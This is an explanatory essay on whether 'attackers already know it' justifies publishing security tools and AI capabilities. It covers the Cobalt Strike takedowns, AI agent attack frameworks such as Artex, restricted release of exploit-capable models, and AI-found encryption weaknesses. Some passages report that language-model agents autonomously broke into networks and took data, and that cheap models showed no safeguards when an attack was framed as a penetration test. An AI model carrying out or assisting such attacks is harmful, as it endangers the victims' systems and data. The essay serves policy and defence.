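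### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike's maker vets customers before selling them the tool. Criminals got it anyway by stealing older versions and removing the licence checks. They used a pirated copy in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, which Microsoft says took over more than 80% of the service's IT system. Over two years, attackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

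In April 2023, Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* announced legal and technical action against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, together with Fortra, which had bought the tool in 2020, and a health-sector security group. They went to court and sent takedown notices to the companies hosting the copies. SecurityWeek reports that they seized more than 200 domains, and that in July 2024 Europol announced the takedown of nearly 600 servers. By March 2025, the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. The partners were getting newly detected copies taken offline in less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits this largely to automation.

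The result shows that a widely copied tool can become much harder to use, even if nobody can recall every copy. But the 80% is Fortra's own figure, and it measures copies rather than attacks. Some attackers had begun switching to Sliver, a free alternative, before the campaign started. If 80 of 100 groups lost their pirated copies and 60 of those 80 moved to another tool, only 20 would be left without one.

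Fortra could also rely on owning the program. An author who gives a tool away usually lets anyone copy and change it, and so has no comparable way to stop them.

### AI attack frameworks

Since 2025, programmers have released free frameworks that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it decide what to do next. HexStrike AI and Villager were early examples. In a security test, such a framework can search a company's network far more thoroughly than a person would have time to.

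The best known of these tools is Artex, which somebody using the name Autumn-27 put on GitHub in August 2026. The user chooses a language model and describes a goal in ordinary words, and Artex sets up AI agents to scout the target, break in and take data. The FBI says that a variety of attackers have used it since at least that month. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

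The FBI says in a notice, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that the framework lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. In one campaign, attackers took about 67,000 people's personal details from South Korean financial institutions. The attackers' own copies of Artex most often ran on cheap Chinese models, which showed no safeguards when the user described an attack as a penetration test.

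On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about attacks with such frameworks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to attackers pairing the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. It also wrote that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the hacking tools the agents ran offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

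Attackers already knew almost everything in these frameworks, in the sense that any of them could have found it. Attacks still rose, because the frameworks carry out attacks as well as supply the knowledge. They search exhaustively, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News, in *What is ARTEX* (2026), that there was "nothing new under the sun", but also that a would-be hacker now needs only the intent.

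Expert attackers did build their own attack tools. In a spying campaign that Anthropic says it disrupted in November 2025, the attackers had written software around its model to chain the stages of an attack together. Anthropic expects such software to be a better sign of the most dangerous users than the techniques people ask a model about. Nine months later, anybody could download something similar. Microsoft says government-backed Chinese hackers used Artex too. This matches what Litvak found with older tools.

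It is harder to say how much of the autumn's rise in attacks the published frameworks caused. Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Capable models were already cheap by then, so the release of Artex in August fits the timing of the rise better than the availability of cheap models does. But new models also came out during the autumn, and attackers may need a few weeks to learn a new tool.

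The frameworks have some disadvantages for attackers. The NCSC calls them noisy and so easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) counted 1,465 machines with Artex control panels open to the internet, although some may belong to honest testers. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have also found security flaws in Artex itself. These findings give some support to the view that defenders gain when attackers use a tool that everyone can study.

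### Taking a tool back

Autumn-27 said in a statement on 8 October that criminal use was "entirely counter to my original intent", and took Artex off GitHub that month. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version was available. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing it.

The argument that attackers already have the tool holds for each person who hosts a copy, since removing one copy among many changes very little. But if everyone who hosts a copy reasons this way, the tool stays easy to find. The campaign against Cobalt Strike suggests that removing most of the copies would at least make attackers work harder.

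ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI, another AI framework, in late September and withdrew the free version about two months later because attackers were using it. People had already made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The project's page had carried a warning to use the framework only on systems the user owned or had permission to test.

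### Vetting, delay and detection rules

Withdrawing a tool after release comes too late, so authors who worry about misuse have to decide on limits beforehand. The strictest of the usual compromises is to sell only to vetted customers. Criminals still got Cobalt Strike, but they had to steal it, and Fortra could pursue the copies afterwards. Vetting suits a finished product for professional testers, who can prove who they are, but it would exclude many of the students and poorly paid administrators whom defenders of release want to help. Charging money without checking the buyer does much less to prevent misuse, and the FBI lists the commercial version of Artex among the ways attackers still get the tool.

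Delaying the release of a flaw makes sense because a patch is on its way, but delaying a tool helps only if someone will use the time to improve defences. Microsoft did not treat the weakness Delpy found as urgent before he published, so waiting a few months would probably have achieved nothing unless he had also announced a release date. A delay would be more useful for a new technique whose targets are already working on a defence. There was nothing in particular to wait for with Artex, since the NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Holding Artex back would still have denied it to attackers for a while, but the NCSC names five other frameworks, and some attackers would have used those instead.

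Publishing detection rules along with the tool takes the author little effort and withholds nothing from honest users. SoS-VO's *Are Researchers Helping Criminal Groups?* encourages testers and researchers to provide such information, together with advice on reducing the damage, which could save time. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against Artex and similar frameworks, appeared on 30 October, about two months after the first known attacks. An author who had tested the tool could have described its traces on the day of release.

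Detection rules released with an attack tool work best against low-skill attackers, who gain the most from free tools and seldom change them. The rules do little against an expert who rewrites the recognisable parts, and they don't help an organisation that isn't watching its network. Many small organisations have nobody to read the alerts, so they would bear most of the harm from a published tool even if its author supplied excellent rules.

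## Applying the argument to dangerous AI capabilities

A company that considers publishing an AI model, a training method or a dangerous discovery can argue, as people who release attack tools do, that attackers already have it or soon will. This became a serious dispute in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over about nine months because it feared misuse. Both sides borrowed ideas from software security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned against borrowing that field's conclusions too. It argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody can assume the same of AI research.

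### Who gains from a publication

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, attackers gain from a publication if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and can use it. Defenders gain if enough people work on a solution, a solution exists, and it can spread without too much trouble or expense. "They already know it" concerns only the first of these conditions.

On that condition, Shevlane and Dafoe are concerned with discovery outside the scientific community. They reject two defences researchers often give for publishing: that somebody else would publish the result anyway, and that a paper makes only an incremental contribution. Either may be true of a single paper, but the "somebody else" is usually another researcher, who could follow the same rule. If five laboratories are about to publish the same method, each can truthfully say that withholding it alone would change nothing, even if the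 five together could keep the method from criminals for a year.

Many criminals search for software flaws, but few train language models, so they are much less likely to discover a new training method on their own. This is a good reason to treat AI research differently from vulnerability research when the concern is crime, but a weaker one when the concern is a government with capable domestic laboratories. Criminals also don't have to discover the method themselves if somebody releases a downloadable model that uses it.

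How much a publication helps attackers depends heavily on its form. A paper on a training method is little help without engineers, data and a great deal of computing power. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, contain the result of that work, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. A publication most helps people who can use it but could not have produced it. Those people may be limited to a few dozen organisations for the paper, but may include anyone who can rent a suitable computer for the weights.

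A software flaw usually has a maker with customers to protect and a routine way of sending them a patch. If a model can imitate any voice from a short recording, banks can stop identifying customers by voice, but no patch can protect a grandmother who gets a call from what sounds like her grandson. Everyone has to learn to hang up on such calls and ring the person back. Biological weaknesses can take even longer to repair, since a new vaccine needs development, trials, factories and people willing to take it.

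The lack of quick repairs is probably the best reason to doubt that software norms carry over, but it doesn't apply to everything in AI, and it does apply to some software. Factory equipment can wait a long time for a patch, and in 2021 many organisations couldn't even find their copies of Log4j. A company that hosts its own model, on the other hand, can change it for every user at once. The kind of publication therefore matters more than whether it concerns AI:

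| What somebody publishes | Who can use it | Whether a repair is possible |
|---|---|---|
| A trick that gets round a hosted model's safeguards | Anyone with an account | The company can block the trick for all users, though variations may still work |
| The same kind of trick for a downloadable model | Anyone with a copy | Only in later versions, which nobody has to install |
| A training method | Organisations with engineers, data and computing power | It depends on what they build with it |
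| Access to a hosted model | Anyone the company accepts | The company can add safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| A model's weights | Anyone with a suitable computer | Nobody can recall the copies |

### Marginal risk and what to compare with

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models, those with downloadable weights. Marginal risk is the harm these models add to what people could do without them. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how much harm people can already do without open models and how well existing defences cope, and then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could deal with the added harm, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had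 not measured marginal risk.

That July the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach. It advised the government to monitor open models for new dangers but not to restrict them yet. Models in 2024 could do little hacking by themselves, so these conclusions about risk are out of date, but the method is still useful. It is in effect a careful version of "attackers already know it". It counts textbooks, search engines and older models among the things attackers already have, so it doesn't treat a model as dangerous merely for repeating information found in any library.

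The problem is that each release adds to what attackers already have when the next one comes out. Suppose 5 of every 100 would-be attackers succeed with the tools of 2024, and each new open model lets 4 more succeed than the best open model before it. After ten releases, 45 succeed, even though every developer can truthfully report an increase of only 4.

A developer deciding whether to release the tenth model can't withdraw the other nine, so its marginal risk is 4. A government making rules for all developers should consider the full 40. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the "incremental contribution" defence applies here too. But measuring risk against a 2024 baseline can also mislead, because defences change. If defenders use the same ten models to fix vulnerabilities, the number of attackers who succeed may end up below 5.

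Developers can also make releasing a model's weights look safer by comparing the release with a hosted model of similar ability. The owner of a hosted model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, which limits how attackers can use it. Illegally resold access loosens those limits but does not remove them. Once attackers have a model's weights, the owner no longer has this control.

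### The case for open models

Outsiders who have a model's weights can test the developer's claims without asking permission. This matters because a company that decides who may test its model can exclude its harshest critics. Outsiders can also study how the model works inside as well as what it produces, and can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, even if the developer has withdrawn it or gone out of business.

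Open models also give defenders tools that they might not otherwise get. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. A volunteer who hasn't been invited into a company's restricted programme can download such a model and run it without sending unpublished code to anyone. For several years, each kernel release had fixed about 500 recorded flaws, but version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Most were minor or in obsolete code, but AI tools found most of the recent ones. Maintainers responded partly by deleting old drivers that had contained dozens of these flaws.

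Restricting the best models also concentrates power. The developer decides which companies get protection first, and its government may influence the choice without the public knowing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA also breaks codes and hacks foreign computers, so it has its own reasons to want some weaknesses left unfixed. People who distrust either the companies or the agency may reasonably prefer that everyone have the same tools.

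These arguments are strong even if attackers have nothing comparable to the model. The best reply is that a company can release weights later but cannot take them back. That favours a delay with a stated end, during which outside researchers and a broad range of defenders have access. An indefinite delay would not address the concern about power.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, because of the model's ability to exploit software flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning,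 so other developers could expect the same from their own improvements.

Anthropic therefore could not honestly have said that attackers already had this ability from its public models. It expected other models to catch up, and wanted defenders to secure the most important systems before then. Carlini and colleagues compared the new models to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge amounts of odd input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders eventually too, but thought attackers might benefit first if developers released models carelessly.

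The head start has probably been months, consistent with the four-month lag Epoch AI measured for downloadable models. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits in October don't show that it matched Mythos Preview, because it started from public fixes, and TechSpot doesn't report how much of the search for new flaws it did on its own.

Dealing with a single flaw takes about four months. Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. Anthropic was also having people check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid swamping maintainers with bad ones, and those checks take time. In 198 checks, reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, which suggests that Anthropic could safely check fewer reports.

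The order of repairs matters when maintainers don't have time to fix every flaw. Suppose a model has found 6,000 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 20 a day, so that they have fixed 2,400 after 120 days. If they chose those at random, an attacker who then finds ten of the 6,000 with an equally good model will on average still be able to use six. Maintainers could do better by starting with the flaws that the model finds most easily, because an attacker's model will probably find those first too. The developer can estimate how easily the model finds each flaw by counting how many separate runs found it.

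Anthropic also made itself partly accountable for findings it kept secret by publishing hashes of various reports and exploits. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can practically work out the document from its hash, but anyone who later gets the document can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. Outsiders still have to wait for the details to judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

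### Two companies and a secret about encryption

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never communicated set up a private connection. It is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. On 9 September 2026, Pimpale argued publicly in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might solve them. According to VandeHei, US officials and the leading AI companies had been discussing the same danger in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google were making much faster progress on the mathematics than expected. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

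On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics. It mentioned discoveries by AI companies but did not describe them. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

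Two separate discoveries within months don't establish that attackers already know, because the companies did not say they had found the same weaknesses, and both used models that nobody outside could get. A third laboratory with a similar model could probably make similar discoveries, but it is much less clear that one with a weaker model could. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. That leaves foreign governments. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so a government might have found them years ago and kept quiet, but it isn't possible to tell from the public evidence whether one did.

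The announcement may have helped such governments even without describing a method. Suppose one of them estimates that a search for weaknesses would cost $100 million in computing power and that success would be worth $1 billion. If its officials think there is only a 5% chance that any weaknesses exist, the search is worth $50 million on average, which is less than it costs. If the announcement raises that chance to 50%, the average rises to $500 million and the search becomes worth starting.

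Some of the reassurances also narrowed a rival's search. The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affects "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Those are the two main families of public-key encryption, so his advice still left much to search, and Pimpale had already suggested looking at public-key encryption in general. A rival probably learned less from these hints than from the news that the search had succeeded twice.

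Defenders could act on the warning without knowing the method, because replacement encryption already existed. Whitehouse said that the replacement protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Withholding the method therefore did defenders fairly little harm, though an organisation that can't replace everything at once would like to know which algorithm is worst affected. Outsiders also can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, and they may have trouble checking the claims even later, because the joint statement contains no hashes like the ones Anthropic published in April.

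Replacing encryption doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. If a message from 2026 has to stay secret until 2036, publishing the method for breaking its encryption in 2029 could expose it, even if everybody had stopped using that encryption by then. Project Zero can publish most software flaws 30 days after a patch because updated machines are safe from them, but it may not be safe to publish a method for breaking encryption until many years after the encryption is replaced.

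Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a different discovery about encryption. With the help of AI, it had found a quantum attack on part of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Attackers probably didn't know about the attack beforehand, but it was safe to publish because they couldn't use it. The people designing new encryption can now take it into account.

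### Keeping a result secret and stopping the research

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research into cryptography at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources quoted in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and to see any significant findings first. One source said that some cryptographers from other countries might lose the right to see their own work.

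Goldwasser supports caution in publishing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research. She is a prize-winning cryptographer who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives open attempts to break it, and that a few laboratories or one country can't contain mathematical discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The United States tried to restrict encryption technology in the 1990s and failed.

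The pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, who mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and the gap is similar for mathematics, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The figures are rough and the source seems to dislike the pause, but they still show how much the expected rate of rediscovery matters. If rivals will soon find a weakness, a company has good reason to look for it now and help everyone replace the encryption, but not to give those rivals the method.

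However, a discovery can leak before its finder publishes it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue makes that fear reasonable. A pause of a few weeks may therefore be justified while a company secures its computers, even if a long one would mostly benefit its rivals.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI systems have flaws too, such as weaknesses that let people get round their safeguards or extract private information from their training data. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed handling such flaws more like software vulnerabilities. It called for a standard report form and for disclosure programmes in which developers promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. It also suggested a central body to pass each report to everyone affected,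 much as CERT/CC does for software.

A central body would be especially useful for AI because one trick often works on models from several companies. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and that company's repair may reveal the trick to attackers. But telling ten companies makes a leak more likely. It is also harder to tell when an AI model has been fully repaired. Adding the missing length check would fix the flaw in the file-transfer program, but a trick that worked on a model 60 times in 100 may still work twice in 100 after a repair, and anyone can try it 100 times.

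Unlike most software makers, a company that hosts a model may be able to check whether attackers already know a trick. If it keeps records of conversations, it can search them as soon as a researcher reports the trick. A long embargo has little point if hundreds of accounts used the trick last month, but if nobody did, there is a good case for finishing the repair before publishing. The search can't cover models that people run on their own machines, and it requires users to accept that the company may read what they wrote.

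### Questions to answer before publishing

Anyone who wants to defend a publication by saying "they already know it" should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who are "they"? Another leading laboratory may have the same ability while almost every criminal lacks it.
2. What do they have? They may suspect that something is possible, know the method, or have a tool that works.
3. What is the evidence? Records of use or a caught attack count for much more than a feeling that the discovery was easy. For a model, the publisher can give the same tasks to the best models already available to everyone.
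4. Who could use the publication but could not have produced it?
5. If attackers would get the knowledge later anyway, how much later, and what could defenders finish in that time?
6. Does a repair exist, who has to install it, and what would stay exposed afterwards?
7. Would a warning without the method be enough for defenders, and how much would the warning itself tell a rival?
8. Would the answers still justify publication if every other laboratory in the same position relied on them too?
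9. If the publisher turns out to be wrong about any of this, can it take the publication back?
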